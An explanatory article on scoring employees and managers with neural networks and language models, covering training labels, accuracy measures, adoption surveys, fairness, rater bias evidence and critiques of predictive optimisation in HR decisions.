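# Scoring employees and managers with neural networks: fairness, accountability and the risks for HR decisions

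## How a neural network scores a worker or manager

Employee scoring means giving each worker or manager in an organisation a number, rank or band for how well they perform or are likely to perform. Employers use these scores to help decide on promotion, pay and dismissal. For most of the twentieth century the scores came from people, usually a line manager filling in an appraisal form. Some employers now get them from a neural network, a model with many adjustable weights that turns inputs, such as length of service, into an output, such as a score. Training adjusts these weights to fit a set of examples. Other employers ask a language model, which is a neural network trained on text, to rate or summarise a person's work.

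Scoring employees with a neural network is a form of algorithmic management, in which software does or supports a manager's work of instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers. The labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, write that employers increasingly use algorithms to allocate tasks, set shifts, assess performance, influence pay and recommend disciplinary measures. Research on the data side is called "talent analytics" or "people analytics". Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Talent Analytics*, trace its growth from manual assessment, through the computer databases and simple statistics of the 1970s, to machine learning from about 2010. Neural networks are one branch of machine learning, the family of methods that fit a model to examples.

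*Is Software Better at Managing People Than You Are?* (Alsever, 2016) reported that General Electric was testing machine learning to find candidates for key promotions. The software took personnel data and profiles from an internal system similar to LinkedIn, and looked for correlations between the careers of successful GE executives and those of other people who had held similar jobs or had similar leadership training. Executives did the final vetting. Alsever describes the method only as machine learning, so it is unclear whether it used a neural network.

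People disagree about whether a neural network's scores improve on a manager's judgement, whether a prediction should ever decide someone's career, and how much control workers should have over the system. Much of that disagreement depends on the details of how the system produces a score.

### From personnel records to a score

This section illustrates the procedure with an invented firm and invented figures. The firm has 500 managers, each with a team of eight, and every year it considers the 50 highest-scoring managers for promotion.

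The firm first chooses an outcome to predict. It cares about good management but has no direct record of it, so it uses an annual survey in which team members rate their manager from 1 to 5, and takes the average of the eight ratings. The recorded outcome that a network has to predict is its label, and a label that stands in for something the employer cannot observe is a proxy label. People choose the label before any computing starts, and that choice determines what the score will mean. If the firm had chosen past promotions, the network would have predicted who gets promoted under the firm's existing habits, not who manages well. Survey ratings also have problems, because eight opinions are few and staff may rate a manager up or down for reasons unrelated to management.

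Qin and colleagues define assessment scoring as estimating P(Y = 1 | x), the probability that an employee with attributes x is competent for the current job. They define promotion prediction as estimating the probability of promotion given a person's record over some period. The two tasks have almost the same form, since both estimate the probability that Y = 1, but the meaning of each score depends on where Y comes from. Qin and colleagues note that most existing research on assessment scoring trains models on the scores that interviewers or managers originally gave, and often overlooks the biases in those scores. A model trained this way tends to estimate whether an interviewer or manager would judge the employee competent.

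The inputs are the facts about a person or team that the firm feeds to the model. The invented firm uses staff turnover, project results, message and meeting records, and past appraisals. Real data sets contain similar information. Qin and colleagues list age, gender, education, appraisals by line managers, promotion and departure records, training histories, reporting lines, and the frequency of emails and instant messages. Some of these can reveal a protected characteristic indirectly. Evening activity, for example, may reveal caring duties. Qin and colleagues also cite a comparison of several standard methods in which fixed personal details alone predicted competence poorly, and they suggest adding text or social-network data. That gives an employer a reason to collect more data, and more personal data.

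An accurate input can still mislead if a relevant fact is missing. Alsever retells a case from Josh Bersin, then an analyst of human-resources technology at Deloitte. A grocery chain used software to find high staff turnover at several stores and fired the manager. The turnover turned out to be seasonal, so the dismissal was unwarranted. The turnover figure was accurate, but the chain either had no input for the time of year or didn't look at it.

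Training comes after that. Write x for one manager's list of inputs, y for the survey rating that manager received, and w for all the weights in the network. The network computes a predicted rating

ŷ = f(x; w).

Inside f, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple curved or kinked function. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Without these functions, the whole network would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. With them, high turnover can lower the predicted rating in a department where people usually stay for years but make hardly any difference in one that hires for the summer, provided that the inputs distinguish the two.

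At the start the weights are random and the predictions are useless. A common measure of how useless is the mean squared error over the n managers in the training data:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ (y − ŷ)².

If a team gave its manager 4.1 and the network's output is 3.3, the error is 0.8, which adds its square, 0.64, to the sum. For every weight, the training program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower L, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers L. It repeats this, often many thousands of times. The importance the network gives to turnover or long meetings comes from their relation to the survey ratings in the firm's records, since nobody writes a rule that either is good or bad. L falls when predictions move closer to the teams' ratings, whatever the teams' reasons for giving them, and it contains no separate term for good management.

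A network with enough weights can reproduce the ratings of the managers in its training data almost perfectly, including chance variation, and still predict badly for anybody else. To check for this problem, called overfitting, the firm trains the network on 400 managers and compares its predictions for the other 100 with their actual ratings. The network's error on those 100 can then be compared with the error from guessing the average rating for every manager. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, guessing the average gives a root mean square error of about 0.5. If the network's error is 0.4, its squared error is 0.16 rather than 0.25, so it accounts for 36 per cent of the variation in ratings. Many employers would find that useful, but it is weak support for distinguishing a manager with a predicted 3.9 from one with a predicted 3.7, since the gap between them is half the network's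 typical error.

Accuracy can make a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome look better than it is. Qin and colleagues report that most machine-learning methods predict promotion with over 90 per cent accuracy, but they also report that promotion data are imbalanced, and the accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the promotion rate. If the invented firm promotes 50 of its 500 managers, a rule that predicts "no promotion" for everybody is right 450 times, or 90 per cent of the time. A model that flags 40 managers, of whom 20 are promoted, and misses the other 30 who are promoted is also right 450 times. Researchers therefore report precision, the share of flagged people who are promoted (here half), and recall, the share of promoted people whom the model flags (here 40 per cent).

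Four hundred examples are not many for a neural network, and a simpler method might do as well. Many of the studies that Qin and colleagues collect use simpler methods, such as a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees. So a product sold as "AI" for promotions may contain no neural network.

One system in Qin and colleagues' survey, built by Ye and colleagues, flags "high-potential" employees early in their careers. Ye and colleagues divided a new employee's first period at the company into slices of time and represented the organisation in each slice as a web of people and the links between them. A neural network designed for such webs, together with measures of how central a person is, condensed each employee's position into a profile. A second network, designed for sequences, processed the profiles in order and classified the employee as high-potential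 or not. Ye and colleagues reasoned that high-potential people are more active than their peers and build up social capital sooner. Qin and colleagues report that the system did well in tests on a real company's data, but they caution that being selected as a high-potential employee does not show that the person really is one. They think later work performance or expert evaluation would provide a better test. They also note that methods of this kind leave out abilities, traits and leadership skills. Someone who does excellent work with few contacts would probably score low.

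Once the hypothetical firm is satisfied with its test, it runs this year's records for all 500 managers through the network and gets a predicted rating for each. It can report these ratings as they are, turn them into ranks, or sort them into bands from A to E. Ranks and bands are easy to read, but they hide how close the ratings are. The manager in 50th place may have a predicted rating of 4.02 and the manager in 51st place 4.01, yet a list of the top 50 would include only the first.

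The firm, not the network, sets the cut-off. It considers the top 50 people because that suits the number of senior posts it expects to fill. It could instead consider everyone above 4.0, though the number would then vary from year to year. A lower cut-off lets in more people who will disappoint, while a higher one excludes more who would have done well, and training the network cannot determine which mistake is worse. Under a top-50 rule, a manager can also drop off the list because somebody else's score rose, even if her own work hasn't changed. Research has mostly neglected this. Qin and colleagues observe that studies of promotion prediction often use only each individual's record, while real companies compare candidates with one another and have quotas to fill. The firm could also use the lowest of the same 500 scores to choose people for dismissal. The typical error would still be 0.4,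 but the consequences for people near the cut-off would be much more serious.

### Asking a language model instead

A firm that uses a language model skips most of this procedure. Someone at the firm writes a prompt that describes what a good manager does, attaches a manager's project reports and colleagues' comments, and asks for a rating from 1 to 5 or a one-page summary. The criteria are in the prompt, and the firm supplies no labels.

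When a language model scores people using criteria written in a prompt, anyone who sees the prompt can read the criteria, and changing them takes a minute. The model also does not learn to imitate the firm's past ratings, unless somebody pastes them in. But the criteria only partly determine the score. How much a missed deadline counts against a grateful team depends on weights learned from enormous amounts of text, and these cannot be read from the prompt. The invented firm could test its network by comparing its scores with the existing ratings of the 100 managers outside the training data. A prompt comes with no such test, so a firm that wants one has to arrange it, for instance by having experienced people rate the same material independently.

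*Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) compared a language model's ratings with those of human experts in a setting close to appraisal. Both rated conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. Two human experts reached between 0.45 and 0.64, even after several rounds of practice at applying the rating scale, and the model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers take this as support for automatic rating at scale, which is fair for their assessment. However, the experts' agreement with each other was only moderate, and the ratings covered conversations rather than a year of somebody's work.

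Departmental ratings of research quality can feed into academic appointment and promotion decisions. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) had three language models score 58 published articles from the School of Information at the University of Sheffield, which had its own quality ratings for them. The models' scores correlated positively and moderately with the department's, whether the models received the full text or only the title and abstract. This suggests that a moderate correlation does not require close study of the work. The sample is small and comes from one department, and the models (two versions of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash) are old by now, so newer ones may well do better.

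There is little good data on how often managers use language models for ordinary appraisals. In October 2026 TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* cited a survey of 1,000 managers by the company Headway, in which 33 per cent had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review. In a similar survey a year earlier, 41 per cent had used AI to draft or revise a review. Company polls like these are worth following up but are not a sound basis for an estimate, and the drop may only reflect different questions or respondents. The surveys also concern writing more than scoring. A manager who asks for a draft still chooses the rating, although a fluent draft that calls someone's year "solid" influences that choice.

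### Fairness of result, procedure and treatment

People who call a score unfair can mean different things. *Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations* (Robert, Pierce and colleagues, 2020) borrows three kinds of fairness from research on how employees react to injustice at work.

Distributive fairness concerns whether people get pay, posts and bonuses in proportion to what they contributed, and how their rewards compare with those of others who do the same work. Procedural fairness concerns how the organisation reaches the decision. Robert and colleagues cite an older list of six criteria, under which a fair procedure is consistent, free of bias, representative of those affected, open to correction, accurate and ethical. Interactional fairness concerns personal treatment, which consists of respect and explanation.

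Their example is a woman who believes her employer underpays her. Distributive fairness concerns whether she earns less than colleagues in the same job, and procedural fairness concerns whether the company gives her a proper way to appeal. If her manager becomes rude after she appeals, that is interactional unfairness, even if she wins.

In the invented firm, a decision can just as easily be fair in one of the three senses and unfair in another. If the 50 managers on the list really are the best 50, the result is fair. But a manager in 60th place whose turnover figure wrongly includes two retirements may have no way to get it corrected, which is a procedural failing. If the firm hears her case and corrects the figure, but she stays in 60th place and learns this from an automatic email that contains a number and no reasons, the remaining fault is in how the firm treated her. A statistical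 check of who made the list would detect neither problem. Research has still focused more on results. Of the 25 design papers on fair AI in organisations that Robert and colleagues reviewed, 18 dealt with distributive fairness.

### How common the tools are

No large survey counts the employers that score staff with neural networks. The available figures cover many kinds of software and vary greatly depending on the question asked.

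The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines algorithmic management as software, "which may include artificial intelligence", that fully or partially automates managers' tasks. A later summary, OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, distinguishes tools that instruct workers (such as by allocating schedules), tools that monitor them (such as by recording work time or location) and tools that evaluate them. Evaluation here means setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance or keeping a leaderboard.

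| Managers whose firms provide the tools | United States | Four European countries (average) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any tool | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instruction | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluation | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

Evaluation tools are much rarer outside the United States than the headline figures suggest. In Europe, the share of firms that have them ranges from 27 per cent in Italy to 40 per cent in France. Across all six countries, fewer firms have tools to sanction poor work (14 per cent) than to reward good work (23 per cent). The evaluation figures do not measure the use of neural networks. The OECD states that the tools are not necessarily AI-powered, so a spreadsheet-like leaderboard of monthly sales would count. Its definition also includes software that collects data on workers without processing it.

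The newest European figures come from a Flash Eurobarometer, a short poll for the European Commission, published in October 2026. It covered small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" companies, so it leaves out the largest employers, who have the most records to train a network on. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42 per cent used AI or algorithmic management and another 21 per cent planned to. It also reports that 36 per cent of all the enterprises interviewed used the tools to monitor performance and productivity. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) gives the same 36 per cent as a share of the companies that use the tools. The second reading must be right, because the same list has customer service at 47 per cent, more than the 42 per cent that use any such tool. About 15 per cent of the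 companies surveyed therefore use the tools to monitor performance. This poll, too, groups AI with other automated systems.

In the same poll, 49 per cent of companies did not trust AI or automated systems for decisions about staff. According to EUbusiness, 90 per cent said that people make the decisions, and only 2 per cent of decisions were fully automated. Those last figures offer limited reassurance, because the invented firm could truthfully answer that people decide when a panel considers the 50 managers on the list and nobody considers the other 450.

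Employees report less monitoring by software than employers do. In a 2024 survey used in *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, 19 per cent of EU employees said that a computer program monitors their performance. The OECD's employer figure for monitoring in four European countries is 67 per cent. The two figures are probably compatible, because a firm counts as an adopter if it provides a single monitoring tool, even if most of its staff never encounter it, and some employees will not know that a program is monitoring them. Eurofound finds algorithmic management most common among clerical workers, technicians and machine operators, and less common among managers, so software probably still evaluates managers less often than the people who work for them.

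In the OECD survey, 60 per cent of managers who use these tools said the tools improved the quality of their decisions, mainly through more information, speed and autonomy. American managers commonly believed that the software reduced bias, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or a net increase. The survey did not check these impressions against actual decisions. Nearly two-thirds of users had at least one concern. The most common, at 28 per cent, was unclear accountability for wrong decisions, followed by difficulty understanding the software's logic and too little protection for workers' physical and mental health, both at 27 per cent. Almost 90 per cent of managers said that their firm had at least one safeguard. Written guidelines were the most common, followed by consultation of workers, at almost two-thirds of firms. The OECD has no evidence yet on how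 well any of these safeguards work.

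## The case for adding model scores to human judgement

Personnel economists, people-analytics teams and employers who favour model scores compare them with human appraisal as firms actually practise it. By that standard, even a modestly accurate network is useful if it adds something to the judgement of a supervisor who sees only part of a person's work, remembers recent events best and may have favourites. A moderate version of the proposal leaves the decision with people and gives them the score as extra evidence. Most of the case for using scores consists of evidence that supervisors judge employees poorly without them.

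### How much of a rating reflects the rater

In *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000) analysed ratings of 2,350 managers in one data set and 2,142 in another. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves. With several raters per manager, the researchers could separate what the raters agreed on from what was particular to one rater. The rater's own tendencies accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in ratings in the first data set and 53 per cent in the second. The manager's actual performance accounted for 21 and 25 per cent, and random error for 11 and 18 per cent. The ratings were for feedback and development, so bosses may rate differently when pay depends on the result.

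Newer estimates of agreement between supervisors are higher. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and found a correlation of 0.65 between supervisors' ratings of the same person, compared with 0.52 in the best-known earlier estimate. Agreement was lower for managerial jobs (0.57) than for other jobs (0.68). If ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.57 means that two supervisors would rank a random pair of managers in opposite orders about 31 per cent of the time (½ − arcsin(0.57)/π), which is a lot of disagreement for a firm that has to choose between the 50th and 51st candidates.

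But some of the disagreement may be useful. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, also found that rater effects accounted for more than 49 per cent of the variation in supervisors' ratings. They point out that one supervisor may know an employee's work with clients while another knows their work in logistics, and both may be right. They calculate that if even a moderate part of the rater effect is real information of this kind, ratings come much closer to accepted standards of reliability. This is a fair defence of supervisors in general, but a weaker one when someone's promotion depends on a single supervisor who sees only part of their work.

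### Higher performance, lower "potential"

Agreement between supervisors does not rule out bias, because two supervisors can share a prejudice. Stronger evidence of bias comes from *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2021), which studied 29,809 management-track employees at a large North American retail chain between 2011 and 2015. The chain used a "Nine Box" grid, a common tool for planning promotions. Every year supervisors gave each subordinate two ratings from 1 to 3, one for past performance and one for potential, meaning what the person could contribute in future. The chain then adjusted the ratings in district and headquarters meetings to keep standards similar.

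In Benson and colleagues' 2022 draft, women were 7.4 per cent more likely than men to get the top performance rating but 28 per cent less likely to get the top potential rating. The potential rating also mattered more for promotion. Moving from medium to high potential was associated with a rise of 9 percentage points in the yearly chance of promotion, compared with about 3 for the same move in performance.

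Each year 12.6 per cent of the men and 11.0 per cent of the women were promoted. When Benson and colleagues adjusted for potential ratings, that gap shrank by 53 per cent. When they had already adjusted for performance, age, length of service, race and location, potential ratings explained 33 per cent of the remaining gap. The appendix to the journal version, Benson, Li and Shue's *Supplemental Appendix* (2025), attributes 0.9 of the 1.6 percentage points to potential ratings. It also shows that the gap would have been about 0.16 points wider without women's better performance ratings. Potential ratings explain the gap in a statistical sense but do not necessarily cause it, because a supervisor who has already decided to promote somebody may give that person a high rating to match.

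Among employees with the same performance and potential ratings, women's next performance rating was on average 0.033 points higher than men's. This is a small difference on a three-point scale, about a third of the difference between employees with medium and low potential ratings. But it suggests that the supervisors' forecasts were unfair, because women's later work should have been worse if they really had less potential. A year later, supervisors still gave women potential ratings 0.048 points lower than those of men who had started with the same ratings.

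Benson and colleagues also looked at people on the margin, who won promotion because many posts in their line of work opened up that year. In this group, women again did better than men after promotion, but the evidence is weaker. The difference, reported in the appendix, is about 0.05 points, roughly one and a half times its standard error (a measure of sampling uncertainty), so it could be due to chance.

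There are several innocent explanations for the lower potential ratings, and the researchers checked the main ones:

- Supervisors might inflate women's performance ratings out of kindness. Employees never saw their ratings, though, so inflating them would have cheered nobody up. Among 1,062 workers with sales records, women also did better on sales per hour relative to target, and still got lower potential ratings.
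- Women might be more likely to leave. In fact men left more often, especially after the chain passed them over.
- Women might take more leave. They did, by about 0.05 months a year, but supervisors would have had to expect around four extra months to justify the gap in potential.
- Women might turn promotions down because of childcare. The researchers could not observe offers, but the gap persisted among older workers and for promotions that required no move.

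The data come from one chain and end in 2015. Still, the sample is large and the pattern holds after many different adjustments, so it is good evidence that routine human forecasts of who will do well can be wrong in the same direction for years.

### Equal ratings, unequal pay

A fair rating can still lead to an unfair reward. In *Gender, Race, and Meritocracy in Organizational Careers*, Castilla (2008) studied a large American service company where supervisors rated performance on a five-point scale and someone else later set pay rises based mainly on those ratings. After he controlled for job and work unit, women and ethnic minorities received ratings as good as those of white men.

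Castilla analysed the salaries of 5,104 employees, comparing people with the same performance rating, job title, work unit, supervisor and education. Salary growth was 0.4 per cent lower for women than for men, 0.5 per cent lower for Black and Hispanic employees than for white employees, and 0.6 per cent lower for employees born outside the United States than for those born there. A rating of "good" instead of average was associated with 1.0 per cent higher salary growth, so the gap between women and men was two-fifths as large as the reward for a good rating. Neither employees nor administrators seemed to be aware of these differences. Castilla attributes them to a lack of transparency and accountability when pay was set, since hardly anyone could compare one rise with another.

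An official commitment to merit may not make managers' decisions fairer. In *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations*, Castilla and Benard ran three experiments in which 445 people with managerial experience recommended bonuses, promotions and dismissals for invented employees. Participants favoured men over equally performing women more when the fictional company emphasised merit. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Castilla suggests that managers watch their own biases less closely once assured that the organisation is fair. A score that looks objective might have the same effect, though the experiments did not test that.

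Castilla's findings give only partial support to model scores. The ratings at the service company were already even-handed on average, and the gap arose when people used them to set pay rises. A better score would not have changed that step. A fixed formula that turned each rating into a pay rise would have closed the gap without a neural network. Castilla instead recommends accountability and transparency in pay decisions. His later paper, *Accounting for the Gap*, tested whether they reduce such differences, and he told MIT News that his research had shown them to be the key factors. In practice, this means publishing the criteria and making at least one person responsible for monitoring the outcomes. Any employer considering a model should compare it with this cheaper remedy as well as with its current appraisal process.

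### One rule that a firm can test and change

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, makes the general argument for models. A model applies one rule to everyone, and an employer can test it on past cases and correct any bias it finds.

In the invented firm from the previous section, the network scores all 500 managers with the same weights, so two managers with identical inputs get identical scores, whoever their bosses are. Human appraisers are not this consistent. Castilla told MIT News that managers' ideas of merit vary widely even within one organisation, and often reflect their own experience as employees. A language model is also less consistent than the firm's own network, since it can rate the same file differently on a second run. The network's consistency has a drawback, because a mistake in its single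 rule affects all 500 managers, while one unfair supervisor affects a team.

A network can also average out the quirks of individual raters. Write y for the rating that a manager received, t for the manager's true performance, and r for whatever the particular rater added or took away, so that y = t + r. A network trained to minimise squared error moves towards the average rating of people with the same inputs x:

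E[y | x] = E[t | x] + E[r | x].

If harsh and generous raters are spread evenly among the people with inputs x, the last term is zero, and the prediction is an estimate of true performance. So a network trained on unreliable ratings can be more reliable than any single rater, if it has enough examples and the inputs are related to performance. This is probably the best reply to the objection that poor ratings can only produce a poor model.

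A formula's clearest advantage over human judgement is that it is easier to test. A supervisor cannot forget which of 500 employees are women and then rate them all again. Benson and colleagues did the equivalent with a simple statistical model. They fitted a formula to the chain's actual promotions, using gender, both ratings and other personal details, then changed the formula or its inputs and calculated who would probably have been promoted.

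| Promotion rule | Gender gap in promotion | Predicted later performance of the people chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The chain's existing practice | 1.7 points in men's favour | (baseline) |
| Ignore gender and potential ratings | 0.6 points in men's favour | Lower |
| Raise every woman's potential rating by one point, up to the maximum of 3 | Women 40% more likely than men | Slightly lower |
| Raise it only for women with the top performance rating | None | Higher |

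The second rule made promotions fairer but chose managers who were predicted to perform worse. Supervisors' opinions about potential were biased, but ignoring them also discarded information that past performance did not contain. This is a good reason to add a model to human judgement rather than replace one with the other. The last rule did better on both fairness and the predicted performance of managers. Benson and colleagues offer it as a demonstration, not a policy, partly because supervisors who knew about the bonus might lower women's ratings to offset it.

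People are harder to correct than models. The chain's supervisors kept underrating women who had just outperformed expectations, and changing supervisors would not clearly have solved the problem. Female managers showed smaller gender gaps in their potential ratings, but they rated everyone's potential lower. Managers who were themselves highly rated gave higher ratings, with wider gender gaps.

### What the model would learn from

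All these advantages depend on the label. Suppose the chain had trained a network on its potential ratings. Supervisors rated women's potential 0.083 points lower than men's on average, so the rater's contribution, r, does not average out to zero. For inputs that are more common among women, E[r | x] is negative, which lowers the network's predictions. Leaving gender out of the inputs would not be enough, because women at the chain tended to be older and to have served longer, so age and length of service would carry some of the same information. For the same reason, a gap of 0.6 points remained in the simulation after the researchers removed both gender and potential.

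The usual test on held-out data would not reveal that a network had learned the supervisors' bias, because the same supervisors gave the held-out ratings. A network that reproduced their bias would predict those ratings better than one that did not, and the firm would record this as higher accuracy. The firm could find the bias only by comparing the scores with something other than those supervisors' ratings, such as how people performed later.

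The chain's potential ratings were also flawed as training labels because supervisors appear to have used them partly to keep people who might leave. The chain recorded a "risk of loss" rating for each employee, and people at higher risk, who were more often men, got higher potential ratings. According to the appendix, this accounts for 12 to 14 per cent of the gender gap in potential ratings. A network trained on these ratings would treat signs that someone might leave as signs of potential.

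The chain had better labels. It could have trained a network to predict the next year's performance rating, on which women did slightly better than men with the same current ratings. But that rating is also a supervisor's opinion, subject to all the rater effects that Scullen and colleagues measured. Sales figures are less subjective, but only a small fraction of the management-track employees had them, and people who sell well do not always manage well. The ideal label would be performance after promotion, which exists only for the people the firm promoted. If the firm held women to a higher standard, the women it promoted are stronger than those it passed over, and a model trained on them may be too optimistic about the rest. Benson and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their simulations.

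To improve on appraisal with model scores, a firm needs a training label that is less biased than its existing ratings. Some firms will have one for some jobs. If the only label is the supervisors' ratings, a network can reduce the noise in them but will preserve any bias the supervisors share.

None of these studies had a neural network choose anyone for promotion. They make a strong case that human appraisal has serious faults, and a weaker one that adding a model would produce better managers. Benson and colleagues list bias-conscious algorithms as a subject for further research. Managers told the OECD that software improves their decisions, but their reports don't show how well the people they promoted performed. A firm with many branches could test directly whether model scores lead to better managers by giving the scores to promotion panels in a randomly chosen half of its regions and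 withholding them in the rest. Two years later, assessors who did not know which panels had seen the scores would compare the new managers on an outcome that the network had not been trained to predict. The firm would also count how often panels overruled the scores.

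## The case against deciding careers by prediction

Some critics accept that supervisors often judge people badly, but still hold that a model's score should not decide who gets promoted or dismissed, whatever the safeguards. They argue first that predictions about individuals are too inaccurate to justify such serious decisions, and second that relying on even an accurate score can wrong the person it describes. A much better model would weaken only the first argument.

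### Seven objections to predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make the argument about weak prediction most fully in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They use "predictive optimisation" to mean using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then making a decision about that individual based on the prediction. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely, including tools for bail, lending, child protection and hiring. They conclude that these systems do not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that their developers promise.

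Wang and colleagues' definition covers a network that predicts how well a manager will perform next year. It leaves out a model that learns from past promotions, because that model imitates human judgement. They think such a model inherits every limitation of human judgement except inconsistency. The invented firm with 500 managers is a borderline case, since its network predicts opinions but the firm treats those opinions as a forecast of who would do well in a senior post.

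**Good predictions may not lead to good decisions.** Kleinberg and other researchers had argued that some policy problems need only a prediction, just as someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues say they found no real problem this simple. A promotion changes a person's work and the team they leave behind, and a firm cannot tell from a low score whether a manager needs training, more staff or a different job. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) likewise recommends studying the effects of a system's decisions, not only its predictions. A randomised trial like the one at the end of the previous section would largely meet this objection. But the outcomes can take years to appear and the results may not apply to another employer, which makes a ready-made tool much less appealing.

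**The label differs from what the employer cares about.** The hiring company HireVue has used sales figures as labels for sales representatives, one-year retention for flight attendants and client ratings for tutors. Wang and colleagues argue that this mismatch matters far more when the result decides what happens to one person than in social science, which also relies on imperfect measures but mostly studies groups.

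**The people in the training data differ from the people the model scores.** HireVue trains its models on people a company has already hired, who are not a random sample of applicants. Past decisions can also distort the data. One hospital model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital, because doctors tended to send them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. If a firm gives managers extra support after a bad year, a network could likewise learn that a bad year is harmless.

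**Social outcomes are hard to predict.** COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A simple model with two inputs was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which used 137. In published results for HireVue, the AUC ranges from 0.68 to 0.81 across industries. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen good performer above a randomly chosen poor one, so the tool puts 19% to 32% of such pairs in the wrong order.

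**Errors fall unevenly on different groups.** Suppose that 50 of the 100 managers in group A would succeed if promoted, but only 32 of the 100 in group B, perhaps because group B has had less training. A network labels each manager "likely" or "unlikely" to succeed. In both groups, 80 per cent of the "likely" managers would succeed, as would 20 per cent of the "unlikely" ones.

| | Labelled "likely" (would succeed) | Labelled "unlikely" (would succeed) | Good candidates missed | Poor candidates labelled "likely" |
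|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 (40) | 50 (10) | 10 of 50, or 20% | 10 of 50, or 20% |
| Group B | 20 (16) | 80 (16) | 16 of 32, or 50% | 4 of 68, or 6% |

The network misses half of the good candidates in group B and a fifth of those in group A. Unless the network predicts perfectly, the firm cannot make both error rates equal across the groups while the labels keep the same meaning in each. Wang and colleagues add that a statistical correction does not change the conditions that made the groups differ. The same arithmetic applies to a human panel, so the objection applies to selecting people by any imperfect forecast.

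Proper appeals are expensive because staff must explain scores, correct data and hear each case, which takes time that automation was supposed to save. None of the eight systems seemed to offer a satisfactory way to contest a decision.

**People adapt to the measure.** In a Chinese company with 104 employees, the best indicator of promotion was the number of colleagues who had commented on, reposted or downloaded a person's work files, according to *Promotion and resignation in employee networks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Staff who learned this could ask their friends to download their files. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025), a literature review for Eurofound, suggests that secretly gaming the system may be harder in an ordinary workplace than on a ride-hailing platform, because supervision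 is more direct. But a supervisor would find it difficult to prove that someone's extra messages served no purpose.

These objections are plausible for employee scoring, but there is little direct evidence for them. None of the eight cases concerns promotion or dismissal. For HireVue, the closest case, Wang and colleagues rate the evidence for four of the seven objections as partial or circumstantial. They attribute this mainly to companies' secrecy and a lack of published research.

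### What "over 90 per cent accurate" means

Qin and colleagues' figure of over 90 per cent accuracy for promotion prediction seems to contradict the claim that prediction is weak. But *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) describes a promotion data set of 54,808 employee records in which only about 8.5 per cent of employees won promotion. On these data, the accuracy of the rule from the first section that answers "no" for everyone is

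100% − 8.5% = 91.5%,

although the rule never identifies anyone for promotion. At the company that Yuan and colleagues studied, where 12 of 104 employees won promotion, the same rule is 88.5 per cent accurate.

Newer results are higher. *Optimizing employee promotion predictions using machine learning* (Benabou and Touhami, 2026) reports 96.21 per cent accuracy on 54,808 records, probably the same data. It compares eight methods, including a neural network, and the two best both used decision trees. If the test data had the original promotion rate, the best model beat the "no" rule by 4.7 percentage points. A model could do that while missing 45 per cent of the promoted employees, provided it raised no false alarms. This comparison may understate the model's advantage, because the study also added artificial examples of promoted employees. If the test data included such examples, the "no"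 rule would have scored much lower.

The label records whether an employee was promoted, not whether they succeeded in the new job. The previous year's rating and the average training score were among the most important inputs, so the model may largely reproduce the employer's own criteria.

Predicting performance itself has proved harder. In *Jointly Predicting Job Performance, Personality, Cognitive Ability, Affect, and Well-Being*, Robles-Granda, Lin and colleagues (2020) recruited 757 knowledge workers in the United States in 2017 and 2018. Each participant got a fitness wristband, a phone app and four Bluetooth beacons, which tracked data such as sleep, heart rate, phone use and time at their desk. The researchers also collected Facebook data from participants who used it. They set some participants aside for outside testing and built their models on the other 554, starting from 927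 candidate inputs. The models predicted five measures of job performance, all self-reported in questionnaires that covered, for example, how often participants completed their core tasks well and how often they behaved badly towards colleagues.

The researchers measured success with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of workers:

τ = (share of pairs in the right order) − (share in the wrong order).

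If there are no ties, the share of pairs ranked in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation. The sensor models had a τ of 0.22 to 0.35, so they ordered about 61 to 67 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Predictions from personality and ability tests had a τ of 0.17 to 0.33, or about 59 to 67 per cent of pairs. The tracking was therefore only slightly more accurate than a few tests. An outside team checked the models on new participants, but only for outcomes other than job performance.

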